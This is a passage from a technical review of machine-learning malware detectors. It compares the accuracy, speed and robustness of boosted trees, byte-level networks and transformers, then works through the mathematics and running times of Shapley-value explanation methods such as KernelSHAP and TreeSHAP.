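MalConv's near tie with the trees on accuracy probably makes it look better than it is. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is closer to what a product needs, Ponte and colleagues found that the trees were still almost perfect and that no network matched them. The 2017 files are also easy to classify. Raff and colleagues compared detectors by AUC, the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On the 2017 collection, MalConv reached 99.8% and a model using prepared features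 reached 99.9%. On a 2018 collection designed to be harder, MalConv reached about 97% and the other model about 99.6%.

The scores on later data are less certain than the others. Reliable dates were missing for most of the programs, so Ponte and colleagues had to use the dates inside the files, which malware authors can falsify. About 43% of the roughly 43,500 files come from the first four months of 2022, so that period heavily influences the result. All the detectors were tested on the same files, though, and the trees' lead over MalConv is wide.

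AvastConv's results probably reflect a training problem, because one of its variants reached 97% accuracy. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) also trained a network of Avast's design, which reached 98% accuracy.

The trees also suit a vendor that has to retrain often. Extracting the features took about seven hours and training on them took only four minutes, while MalConv took nearly 20 hours to train. When new malware arrives, a vendor using trees has to extract features only from the new files, but one using a network has to train it on all the bytes again.

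### How some networks beat the trees on speed, and what they lose

The trees take 0.14 seconds because the detector first has to parse the file and compute its features. BBDnn skips this step and works directly from the file's first 100 kilobytes. Demetrio points out that a malformed file can't stop byte-level networks like this one, because they need no parser.

Classifiers lose little accuracy on ordinary test files when they read only the start of each file. Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer was 98.1% accurate when it read the first 50,000 bytes of each program and 98.5% accurate when it read 200,000. In the 2020 study, MalConv was 91.3% accurate when it read up to two megabytes and 91.1% accurate when it read whole files, some of them more than 200 megabytes long.

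But content outside the window, harmless or malicious, cannot affect the score. Ponte and colleagues suggest that this partly explains BBDnn's high robustness score of 0.79, because some of the alterations in their tests fell outside the window. The robustness score may therefore reflect the choice of tests more than the network's ability to recognise altered malware.

Networks also have to learn the file format from examples, while the EMBER extractor supplies header and import information directly. Ponte and colleagues suggest that this information changes less over the years than a program's code and data. That could explain why the trees hold up better on later files.

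The networks' speed advantage depends heavily on the extraction software. Kurlandski and colleagues extracted EMBER features in 0.007 to 0.014 seconds per file on a 20-core server. These times may be so short because the server processed several files at once. Ponte and colleagues themselves took seven hours to process 600,000 training files, or about 0.04 seconds each. If an endpoint could extract features in 0.01 seconds, the trees would be about as fast as BBDnn.

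### The cost of guaranteed robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration below a certain size can change the verdict on a file. The 24 variants in EXE-Bench obtain this guarantee in two ways, which require very different amounts of computation.

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a file, deletes or masks random bytes in each, scores every copy and takes the majority verdict. In EXE-Bench the detector scored 100 copies of each file, so it did about 100 times as much computation. MalConv with byte masking took about 2.4 seconds per file instead of 0.02. BBDnn with random deletions took about 3 seconds, and the slowest variant, based on NGramConv, took between 4.2 and 5.3 seconds.

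*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) shows that the time per file grows with the number of copies. On a processor without a graphics card, plain MalConv took 0.013 seconds per file, while masking took 0.29 seconds with 20 copies and 1.55 seconds with 100. The AUC hardly changed, at 98.75% with 20 copies and 98.70% with 100, so 20 copies would be enough for an ordinary verdict, in about a fifth of the time. The guarantee needs many more, about 4,000 for the deletion method according to Ponte and colleagues, which would take about a minute per file at the speeds measured in 2024.

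Chunk-based methods split the file into pieces, score each piece once and take the majority verdict. An alteration confined to a few pieces can't overturn a large majority. Twelve pieces of a file contain no more bytes than the whole file, so a convolutional network does about as much arithmetic on them as in a single pass over the file. Variants with fixed-size pieces or a fixed number of pieces took about 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, and most were at least as fast as the plain networks. Variants that take pieces in proportion to the file's length were slower, at about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

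The guarantees did not improve the robustness scores of the stronger networks. Plain BBDnn scored 0.79, its fixed-size chunk variant 0.58 and its random-deletion variant 0.61. A guarantee covers only small alterations, whereas the benchmark also included alterations of several megabytes. Chunks did improve the scores of NGramConv and AvastConv, but these started so low that the best result was only 0.19. The certified variants' scores could even be too high, because Ponte and colleagues tested them only with files altered to fool other detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing.

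### How much speed counts in the overall ranking

EXE-Bench ranks the detectors by the plain average of the four scores. The trees come first with 0.86 and BBDnn second with 0.85.

To see how much each score affected the ranking, Ponte and colleagues removed one score at a time and ranked the detectors again. By one measure, removing speed changed the order most, lowering the rank correlation with the original ranking to 0.25, where 1 means an identical order. By a second correlation measure, robustness had slightly more influence than speed. Without speed, BBDnn with random deletions rose from 22nd place to 4th, but the top three detectors stayed the same.

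The influence of speed also depends on the choice of time scale. The expression e^−t uses a scale of one second, so a detector loses little for taking a tenth of a second and nearly everything for taking three seconds. A more general version is e^(−t/scale), and the table shows the overall score for three scales.

| Scale | Boosted trees | BBDnn | BBDnn with random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
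| 1 second, as in EXE-Bench | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 10 seconds | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

BBDnn clearly beats the trees if a tenth of a second is a serious delay. A scale of about three quarters of a second would already put it level with them, though rounding in the published scores means the true point could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1 second. Ponte and colleagues also tried 1/(1 + t) as the speed score and found no meaningful change, but that formula has the same one-second scale.

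No single scale suits every use. Holt and Raff's early deployments had to finish within 100 milliseconds, while a vendor's data centre can take several seconds to check a suspicious file. Ponte and colleagues provide a dashboard that lets readers change the weights of the four scores.

The average leaves out memory use and interpretability. If two detectors are equal on the other four measures, they get the same score even when one has rules anyone can read and the other gives verdicts nobody can explain. EXE-Bench can therefore show which detectors are accurate and fast, but not how much accuracy or speed would be lost by using a readable one.

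### What researchers gained by enlarging MalConv

Convolutional networks for images usually improve with more layers, so Raff and colleagues tried up to 13 in the original MalConv study, but performance got worse. More layers also took more memory, and the network had to shrink its intermediate results so quickly from one layer to the next that it learned less. They chose a single layer of wide filters.

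Even that design took more than a month to train on a machine with 128 gigabytes of graphics memory. Most of that memory held filter results for every window of every file, although the network uses only the highest result from each filter.

The network in the 2020 study avoids this waste by processing each file in pieces and recording only the window where each filter gave its highest result. It then runs again on those windows alone and learns from them. Memory use depends on the number of filters rather than the length of the file. Training needed 1.1 gigabytes instead of 128, and a pass through the training files took 70 minutes instead of 21.5 hours, even though the network now read every file in full.

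Raff and colleagues used part of this saving to build a better network. Each of MalConv's filters covers about 500 bytes, so MalConv can't learn that a clue in one place changes the meaning of a clue elsewhere. For example, code that encrypts data may suggest ransomware, but it is less suspicious in a program that never opens the user's files. The new version first computes a summary of the whole file, then uses it to give less weight to filter results from regions that matter less in that context.

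The new version of MalConv raised accuracy on the 2018 files from 91.3% to 93.3%. In the 2024 timings, it took 0.058 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, more than four times as long as plain MalConv. Its AUC was 98.0%, still below the 99.6% of the model with prepared features.

Making the networks larger didn't help. Raff and colleagues tested up to six layers in both versions, and a single layer was always at least as good. Extra filters made no difference to MalConv, which already classified more than 99.9% of its training files correctly and so had almost nothing left to learn from them. Its errors came from failing to generalise to new files.

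### Transformers and large byte models

Recent transformers for malware avoid the full computation of standard attention. Eljamal and Hendawi's MalwareFormer first shortens the byte sequence with a convolution. Its 12 layers then apply attention only within limited windows, and half of them also merge neighbouring items, so later layers have less to process. With a fixed window, the computation grows in proportion to the input length rather than its square.

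MalwareFormer had an accuracy of 98.35% on the first 50,000 bytes of each file, compared with 97.98% for the Avast network and 95.71% for a version of MalConv. It made 113 fewer errors than the Avast network on about 30,000 test files, but the Avast network had a slightly higher AUC. All three flagged about 2% or more of harmless files as malware. For files with very high entropy, MalwareFormer's false positive rate was 14%.

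Combining several transformers doesn't seem to add much either. *Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) turns each program into text, a graph, an image and a sound signal, and uses a separate transformer for each. The system was 98.3% accurate on a collection of 201,549 files. MalwareFormer's collection has the same number of files, so it is probably the same one, though the test files may differ. The image transformer worked better after Howard and colleagues cut it from 12 layers to 8.

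EXE-Bench contains no transformers because training them would have needed too much graphics memory. Ponte and colleagues cite an inference time 571% above MalConv's as a further reason, but in Kurlandski and colleagues' results that figure is for Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Mamba processes its input in order and keeps a running summary, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the input's length.

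Kurlandski and colleagues compared Mamba with MalConv's 2020 successor and with HRRFormer, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation. Mamba and HRRFormer each had about 60 million parameters, 24 times as many as MalConv's successor. All the times below come from powerful data-centre graphics processors.

| Network | Seconds per file | Best detection accuracy | Best overlap between predicted and actual behaviours |
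|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv's successor | 0.07 | 97.0% | 0.32 |
| HRRFormer | 0.26 to 0.36 | 96.8% | 0.13 |
| Mamba | 0.46 | 97.3% | 0.45 |

Mamba's extra computation raised detection accuracy by 0.3 percentage points but did not improve AUC. It did better at listing a malicious program's behaviours. In that task, a prediction scores 1 if it matches the correct list exactly. The extra capacity seems more useful for describing malware than for detecting it. The tests excluded packed files, so they don't show how the networks would perform on the full range of files that reach an endpoint. In slides for the same work, Kurlandski and colleagues still describe prepared features as the industry standard and raw-byte networks as intriguing to researchers.

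CrowdStrike, a security company, has trained much larger models. In *Large Byte Model*, Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) took existing language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on the bytes of compiled programs. They added 5,120 tokens, each standing for a common byte sequence, which roughly halved the length of the input. An analyst can give the model a piece of a program and ask in ordinary language whether it is malicious, which family it belongs to or what it does.

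At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up about 16 gigabytes, thousands of times as much as MalConv. A language model uses nearly all its parameters for each token, and a 128-kilobyte piece of a program becomes about 70,000 tokens. Processing one piece therefore takes more than 500 trillion multiplications, over 100,000 times as many as MalConv needs for two megabytes. An average file in CrowdStrike's collection fills 3.5 such pieces.

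In return, the larger model scored 89% on labelling files as malicious or harmless, compared with 82% for the smaller one. Three general-purpose language models scored between 63% and 77% on a sample of 400 files, though newer versions have since replaced at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test files differ from those in EXE-Bench, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, 89% is low for a detector, especially as Störtz and colleagues left out packed files. The larger model identified the malware family 69% of the time. CrowdStrike has given the model to a limited number of analysts, who can use its answers as a starting point and wait longer for them than someone opening a file.

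## Computing an explanation after the verdict: methods and running times

A feature attribution divides a classifier's score among the features. For example, one suspicious import might account for 40 points of a score of 90. Most methods find these shares by running the classifier many times on altered versions of the same file, which can take thousands of times as long as the original verdict. Decision trees allow a faster method, which explains a verdict from boosted trees of moderate size in a few milliseconds, usually less time than the detector has already spent extracting features.

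### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods use a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In a detector, the features are the participants and the score is what they produce together. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature joins a group of other features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

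Here d is the number of features, and the sum covers every subset S that leaves out feature i. Each subset contains |S| features, and v(S) is the score when the model receives only those features. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket gives the weight of each subset, and the second gives the change in the score from adding feature i.

A toy detector might score files from 0 to 100 using three features. The example file is packed, imports WriteProcessMemory and has no digital signature.

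| Features the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Packed | 30 |
| Import | 40 |
| No signature | 20 |
| Packed, import | 80 |
| Packed, no signature | 40 |
| Import, no signature | 50 |
| All three | 90 |

Four of these subsets leave out packing, so its Shapley value has four terms.

| Features already present | Score before adding "packed" | Score after | Change | Weight | Change × weight |
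|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 20 | 1/3 | 6.67 |
| Import | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1/6 | 6.67 |
| No signature | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| Import, no signature | 50 | 90 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.33 |
| **Total** | | | | | **30** |

The weights reflect the six orders in which three features can be added. Packing is added first in two of them, so the empty subset has a weight of 2/6.

The same calculation gives 40 for the import and 10 for the missing signature. The three values add up to 80, the difference between the file's score of 90 and the score of 10 with no features. Shapley values always add up to this difference. They also divide joint effects equally. Packing alone adds 20 points and the import alone adds 30, but together they add 70, so each receives half of the extra 20.

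A model can't score a partial list of features, so the explanation software has to fill in the missing values. It can take them from one fixed baseline, or it can draw them from many background files and average the scores, which multiplies the computation. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out that the features of a PE file depend on each other, yet either method can combine one file's byte counts with another file's entropy.

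### Why the exact sum is out of reach

Each feature is either present or absent, so every added feature doubles the number of subsets, and with d features the model has to score 2^d of them. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, count 2^(d−1) terms for each feature, or four when d is 3.

| Features | Subsets | Time at one microsecond per subset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 microseconds |
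| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 39 | about 550 billion | more than 6 days |
| 2,400 | a number with 723 digits | never finishes |

The last row has about as many features as a real detector's input, such as the EMBER2024 feature set. Practical methods therefore either estimate the values from a sample of subsets or use the structure of a particular kind of model to avoid listing the subsets.

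### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works on any classifier because it uses only the classifier's inputs and scores. It does not compute Shapley values. Instead, it fits a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one file. Kulkarni and Stamp (2024), in *XAI and Android Malware Models*, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps for each explanation:

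1. Make many altered copies of the file's features.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a linear one with few features, and read its weights as the explanation.

The classifier runs once on each copy, and the user can choose the number of copies. With a byte-level network that takes 0.02 seconds per file, 1,000 copies would take 20 seconds.

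Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP in 2017 as part of SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It also runs the classifier on altered copies and fits a linear model to the results. But each copy represents a subset of the features, with the rest filled in from background data, and the weights come from a formula. As Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, explain, a subset of k features gets a weight in proportion to

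(d − 1) / [ C × k × (d − k) ]

where C is the number of subsets of that size. The fitted values must also add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no features. If the fit uses every subset, the result is exactly the Shapley values. In the toy example, the six subsets other than the empty and full ones have equal weights, and the fit returns 30, 40 and 10 again.

With more features, KernelSHAP has to rely on a sample of subsets. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a software guide, gives the default sample as twice the number of features plus 2,048. RAPIDS, a library for graphics processors, uses the same default, and SHAP, the best-known library for these methods, documents it for a related sampling method. For a detector with 2,400 features:

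2 × 2,400 + 2,048 = 6,848 subsets

With EMBER2024's 2,568 features, the number of subsets is 7,184. If the software fills in the missing features from 100 background files, it must run the classifier 100 times per subset, or 684,800 times for one explanation of the 2,400-feature detector.

Boosted trees can complete that many runs fairly quickly. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) reports that a model with 300 trees took about 0.8 microseconds per record on a Windows computer when it scored 5,000 records at once. At that speed, 684,800 runs would take a little over half a second, not counting the time to fit the linear model. That is around four times as long as EXE-Bench's boosted trees needed for the whole verdict, which took about 0.14 seconds.

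Byte-level networks are much slower to explain this way. An analyst could divide a file into 100 pieces and treat each as one feature, which would reduce the default sample to 2,248 subsets. MalConv took about 0.02 seconds per file in EXE-Bench, so even with a single fixed filler for the missing pieces, one explanation would take about 45 seconds. Using fewer pieces would save little time, because the 2,048 in the formula stays the same.

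KernelSHAP's default number of subsets may also be too small for thousands of features. In Jethani and colleagues' tests on tables with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 classifier runs to match the accuracy of their own method. With 2,400 features, the default provides fewer than three subsets for each value it must estimate. More subsets would reduce the random error but increase the running time proportionally.

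Kulkarni and Stamp timed several explanation methods on models that sort Android malware into families. They had 468 features but kept only ten for the SHAP methods, because KernelSHAP took too long with more. On an ordinary laptop, KernelSHAP took about an hour. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, took about 53 seconds in a comparable experiment on 41,382 apps, or 1.3 milliseconds per app. Part of this difference comes from the models, since the two methods explained different kinds. LIME took about 30 seconds, but it explained individual apps rather than the whole collection.

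### Gradient methods

Explaining a neural network's verdict can take far fewer runs, because the software has access to the network's internal calculations. A gradient measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. The computer scores the file in a forward pass, then works backwards through the network to compute the gradients for all the inputs at once. The backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so a plain gradient takes about as much computation as three verdicts, regardless of the number of input features.

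A plain gradient can miss an important feature if the score has already levelled off. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by changing a neutral input into the real one in small steps. The method averages each feature's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. With 50 steps, it needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For MalConv, that would take roughly three seconds on the EXE-Bench processor, compared with 45 seconds for KernelSHAP on 100 pieces. The backward pass also needs more memory than ordinary scoring.

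Other gradient methods include SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP, which passes shares of the score back through the network layer by layer to approximate Shapley values relative to a set of background inputs. In Jethani and colleagues' image tests, integrated gradients took about 0.05 seconds per image, DeepSHAP 0.3 seconds and KernelSHAP 27 seconds.

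MalConv's design limits what a plain gradient can show. Its filters keep only their highest results, so at most 128 windows of about 500 bytes can affect the gradient. All other bytes get a value of zero, even if they contain a second copy of the same suspicious pattern. MalConv also represents each byte as eight learned numbers, each with its own gradient, and the software has to combine these eight gradients into one value per byte before an analyst can use the result.

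### TreeSHAP and the size of the trees

Gradients are not useful for explaining a decision tree's score, because a small change in a feature usually leaves the score unchanged. TreeSHAP instead uses the trees' structure to compute Shapley values without listing every subset of features.

In a toy tree, the first test might check whether a file is packed and the second whether it imports WriteProcessMemory. A file that passes both scores 1, and any other file scores 0. Each test splits the training files that reach it in half. When a feature is missing, the usual form of TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training files. For a file that passes both tests, the score is therefore 1/4 with no features, 1/2 with either one, and 1 with both. TreeSHAP assigns 3/8 to each feature, and the two values add up to 3/4, the difference between the score with both features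 and the score with none.

Only the features tested on the way to a leaf can affect that leaf's contribution. TreeSHAP therefore goes through each tree once and, for each path, keeps running totals for each group size instead of for every group of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the running time as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in each and D their depth. The formula doesn't include the total number of features, so going from 39 features to 2,400 would not slow TreeSHAP down unless the model also needed more or larger trees.

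As trees get larger, explanation time grows much faster than prediction time. To be scored, a file follows one path through each tree, which takes at most D tests in a tree of depth D. To explain the score, TreeSHAP visits every leaf, and a full tree of that depth has 2^D leaves.

| For one full tree | Depth 6 | Depth 12 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 64 | 4,096 | 64 times |
| Prediction steps (D) | 6 | 12 | 2 times |
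| Explanation steps (L × D²) | 2,304 | 589,824 | 256 times |

Increasing tree depth from 6 to 12 barely changes prediction time, but it could increase the time to compute an explanation from one millisecond to a quarter of a second.

Real trees are usually far from full. One benchmark model with a depth limit of 16 had about 613 leaves per tree, whereas a full tree of that depth would have 65,536. Many libraries also let engineers limit the number of leaves. The malware models in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* had at most 64 leaves per tree. With that limit, going from depth 6 to depth 12 would multiply the explanation time by 4, compared with 256 for full trees.

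Doubling the number of trees doubles both times. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) reports SHAP times for forests of different sizes on an artificial dataset. Explaining 100 records took 24 seconds with ten trees, 216 seconds with 100 and 1,129 seconds with 500. Accuracy on the test data was 98% with ten trees and 99% with both 100 and 500, so going from 100 to 500 trees made explanations take about five times as long with no visible gain in accuracy. These times are far longer than TreeSHAP's in other tests, which suggests inefficient software, but their growth fits the formula.

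### Faster versions of TreeSHAP

Several newer algorithms reduce the effect of tree depth on running time. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) review the earlier ones in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*. FastTreeSHAP's second version and Woodelf remove one factor of D, but both need a preparation step that grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeSHAP avoids this step but suffers from rounding errors.

Wettenstein and colleagues' own method replaces the count of subsets with an average over a probability. In the toy tree, let p be the probability that the import is present. Adding "packed" raises the score by 1/4 if the import is absent and by 1/2 if it is present, so the expected increase is 1/4 + p/4. Its average over p from 0 to 1 is 3/8, the same Shapley value as before. On a longer path, the computer multiplies one factor per feature instead of going through every combination of features. Eight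 fixed values of p were enough to match the precision of the computer's numbers, even for very deep trees. The running time therefore grows with the number and size of the trees, but no longer has an extra factor for depth.

They compared this method with classic TreeSHAP on 12 models, none of them malware detectors. On an ordinary server processor, the method was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast, with a median of 3.8. The table shows the four largest models, each with trees up to 16 levels deep.

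| Model | Trees | Classic, processor | Classic, graphics card | New, processor | New, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 1,000 | 7.8 ms | 1.6 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.6 ms |
| House prices | 1,000 | 29.0 ms | 8.4 ms | 7.7 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Forest types | 8,000 | 0.18 ms | 0.04 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Clothing images | 10,000 | 51.8 ms | 14.1 ms | 5.6 ms | 2.4 ms |

The times are averages per explanation over 1,000 records. Explanations for the forest-type model are so quick because its trees had only two or three leaves on average. For all four models, the new method on an ordinary processor was faster than the classic method on a graphics card. This matters for endpoints without a suitable graphics card, though an ordinary laptop would be slower than the server used in these tests.

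Both kinds of TreeSHAP can also compute how much a pair of features contributes jointly, such as the extra 20 points for packing and the import in the first example. Pairs take longer to compute than single features. For the census model, the new method took about 24 milliseconds per record for all pairs and 1.3 milliseconds for single features, while classic TreeSHAP took 325 milliseconds for the pairs.

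XGBoost (2026), a widely used library for boosted trees, adopted the new method in version 3.3.0. Its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, mention better numerical stability as well as speed. Classic TreeSHAP's rounding errors became serious in trees more than 32 levels deep. Developers who run SHAP's own software on an XGBoost model also get the faster version, because it passes the computation to XGBoost.

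All these times are for the form of TreeSHAP that uses the training files' branch shares. A second form fills in missing features from real background files, and the two give different values when features are correlated, as they are in PE files. Background files add a lot of computation. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that with 100 of them, SHAP's software took 177 seconds on one dataset and 5,428 on another. A graphics processor reduced these times to 11 and 160 seconds.

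Mohammadi and colleagues extend the averaging idea to any model whose score is a sum of products with one factor per feature. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the software calculates in advance how much computation is enough. For a medical model with 396,065 features, an exact calculation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds.

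### Explanation times on network traffic

Tolay's August 2026 study measured TreeSHAP's running time on three kinds of tree model. The models had to separate attacks from harmless traffic, using network traffic records with 39 features each from 105 internet-connected devices. Although the study didn't use program files, its times are still informative for malware detection because TreeSHAP's running time depends on the trees, not on what the features describe.

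Three models each caught about 97% of attacks: a single decision tree, a random forest (which trains many trees independently and combines their results), and a set of boosted trees from XGBoost.

| Model | Trees, maximum depth | False positive rate | 5,000 predictions | 5,000 explanations | Ratio | One explanation on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 150, depth 20 | 0.23% | 0.025 s | 700.8 s | 28,217 | 126 ms |
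| Single tree | 1, depth 20 | 0.97% | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 13,026 | 1.3 ms |
| XGBoost | 300, depth 8 | 0.46% | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 358 | 3.3 ms |

Tolay warns against judging models by the ratio of explanation time to prediction time. The single tree is 36 times worse than XGBoost by that measure, although its explanations took only about four times as long. Its ratio is high because it predicts almost instantly, and a slower classifier with the same explanation time would have had a better ratio.

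The results also depend on how many records the software explains at once. XGBoost took 3.3 milliseconds for one explanation but 0.3 milliseconds each in a batch of 5,000. The single tree was faster than XGBoost for one record and slower for a large batch. An endpoint usually checks files one at a time, so the last column of the table is more relevant there. The totals for 5,000 explanations are more relevant to a vendor's data centre, though Tolay measured each of them only once.

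The forest took 476 times as long as XGBoost to explain the full batch. Most of that gap seems to come from tree size. For each explanation, the forest needed about 0.9 milliseconds per tree, close to the 1.1 milliseconds for the single tree of the same maximum depth. XGBoost's trees were at most eight levels deep and took about a thousandth of a millisecond each. Software must also account for some of the gap. Tolay used XGBoost 3.4.0, which probably includes the new algorithm, but in Wettenstein and colleagues' tests that algorithm was at most 10.6 times as fast as classic TreeSHAP.

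A security team that wants the forest's lower false positive rate would have to wait longer for explanations. Tolay projects that explaining all 3.1 million test records would take about 120 hours with the forest and 15 minutes with XGBoost. But the forest's 126 milliseconds per explanation could be acceptable if the detector produces one only when it raises an alarm.

Tolay also tested whether explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly. He took 100 records, half of them attacks, and slightly changed up to nine measurements, such as packet rate and size. He kept only changes that left the verdict the same and moved the model's confidence by no more than five percentage points. He then compared the five most important features before and after, scoring their overlap from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (the same five features). The average score was 0.89 for the forest, 0.87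 for the single tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. In a typical XGBoost case, one of the five features changed.

XGBoost's explanations were the fastest to compute in bulk but the least stable, though its rankings of all 39 features still agreed closely. For all three models, the sizes of the values changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic. Larger changes to the input made the explanations less stable. These results don't show which explanations were correct, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

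### Explaining only some of the verdicts

A detector doesn't have to explain every file. Tolay compared several rules for choosing which cases to explain, using a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless records. Explaining only the alarms saved about 51% of the work but left missed attacks unexplained, because the model had labelled them harmless. Explaining only uncertain cases, with an attack probability between 40% and 60%, saved more than 99.5% of the work but covered almost none of the attacks. Many missed attacks had scores well below that range.

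Tolay's preferred rule is to explain every alarm and any other record whose attack probability exceeds a very low threshold, 0.65% for XGBoost. He set the threshold on separate data so that the rule would cover about 95% of missed attacks. This saved between 15% and 23% of the work, depending on the model, or between 28% and 32% if he accepted 90% coverage. When about 95% of the records were attacks, as in the original data, the rule saved less than 3% because nearly every record needed an explanation.

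Malware detection has the opposite mix. In the earlier example, where an organisation receives 10,000 new files a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 19 alarms. Explaining only those would avoid 99.8% of the explanations. Covering missed malware too would take much more computing. In Tolay's test, the XGBoost rule with 95% coverage explained about 53% of the harmless records (calculated from his totals). At that rate, the organisation would have to explain about 5,300 files a day, mostly to cover the one malicious file its detector had missed.

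Whether this matters depends on the explanation method. The table combines these numbers with the times for single explanations, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Explanation method | Time for 19 alarms | Time for 5,300 files |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP on Tolay's XGBoost model | 0.06 seconds | 18 seconds |
| TreeSHAP on Tolay's random forest | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| KernelSHAP on MalConv, 100 pieces | 14 minutes | 66 hours |

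The organisation could explain every file with very little processor time across all its computers if it used boosted trees. If it used KernelSHAP on a byte-level network instead, it would have to explain only the files that raise alarms, much as detectors reserve their most compute-intensive checks for doubtful files.

### Training a second model to explain the first

FastSHAP, by Jethani and colleagues, does most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network. This network takes the same input as the classifier and predicts the Shapley values in a single forward pass.

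FastSHAP trains its second network without correct Shapley values, because computing them for thousands of examples would take too long. At each training step, it picks an example and a random subset of its features, and the network predicts a Shapley value for each feature. FastSHAP adds up the predictions for the features in the subset, compares the total with the actual change in score that the subset causes, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. KernelSHAP solves the same fitting problem separately for every example, whereas FastSHAP trains one network for all of them. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible predictions are exactly the Shapley values.

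On four small tables of data, other sampling methods needed at least 200 classifier runs to match the accuracy of one FastSHAP pass. Jethani and colleagues also timed FastSHAP on two collections of images, using a graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, training took 693.57 minutes. Explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes, compared with 453.69 minutes for KernelSHAP. Each explanation therefore saved about 0.454 minutes, and FastSHAP made up for its training time after

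693.57 / 0.45365 ≈ 1,530 explanations

The other break-even points follow in the same way.

| FastSHAP compared with | Break-even on CIFAR-10 | Break-even on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,530 | 135 |
| DeepSHAP | 130,000 | 25,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 800,000 | 170,000 |
| Grad-CAM, another gradient method | 2 million | 560,000 |

FastSHAP soon takes less total time than KernelSHAP, but it has to produce hundreds of thousands of explanations before it takes less than most gradient methods. The methods also compute different things. When Jethani and colleagues removed the parts of the images that each method ranked as most important, the classifier's accuracy fell furthest with FastSHAP's rankings. When they kept only those parts, one version of KernelSHAP did better than FastSHAP.

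A malware vendor would have to retrain the second network after each update to the classifier, because the network learns to explain one particular version. This could still take less time than KernelSHAP if the vendor explains thousands of files between updates. The method would offer little benefit for boosted trees, since TreeSHAP already computes exact values in milliseconds without training. It is more promising for byte-level networks, where the second network could assign values to pieces of a file as it did to patches of an image.

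There seems to be no published test of FastSHAP on a malware detector. The image results may not carry over, because the test images closely resembled the training images, while new malware often differs from older files. The second network's estimates could therefore be least accurate for unfamiliar malware, where an explanation would be most useful to an analyst.

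## Whether the explanations are reliable and help analysts

TreeSHAP can explain a verdict in milliseconds, but exact Shapley values can still mislead the people who read them. Even an explanation that describes the model correctly may not help an analyst decide what to do about a file.

### What SHAP explains

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur argue that Shapley values have no meaning until an analyst decides which features or groups take part, what replaces a missing feature and which background files supply the replacements. Different decisions can give different values for the same model and file. Each set of values is mathematically correct for the game between features that the analyst has set up, but that game may have little to do with how the malware behaves.

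Interventional SHAP replaces some of a file's features with values from background files, regardless of the values of the features it keeps. For a packed file, it might combine the file's high section entropy with the low-entropy byte statistics of an ordinary text editor. No real program has this combination, so the model was never trained to score it. Mohseni and colleagues prove that these mixtures differ statistically from real files whenever the feature groups depend on each other.

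Conditional SHAP takes replacement values from files that match the known features. For example, if the section features show packing, the byte statistics come from packed files. This keeps the combinations realistic, but the method can credit a feature because it is informative about other features, even if the model never uses it.

Both problems affect real malware data. Mohseni and colleagues found that the byte histogram, byte-entropy and string features were correlated in the 2018 version of EMBER and in BODMAS, another collection of Windows programs. In EMBER2024, features from the header, imports and digital signature together provided information that they did not provide separately.

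### How a feature loses credit to its copies

A toy detector might use a single feature, the file's entropy. It gives one file a score of 90, while the average file scores 10, so entropy gets credit for the whole 80-point difference. An engineer then adds an exact copy of the entropy feature to the data, but the detector does not use the copy.

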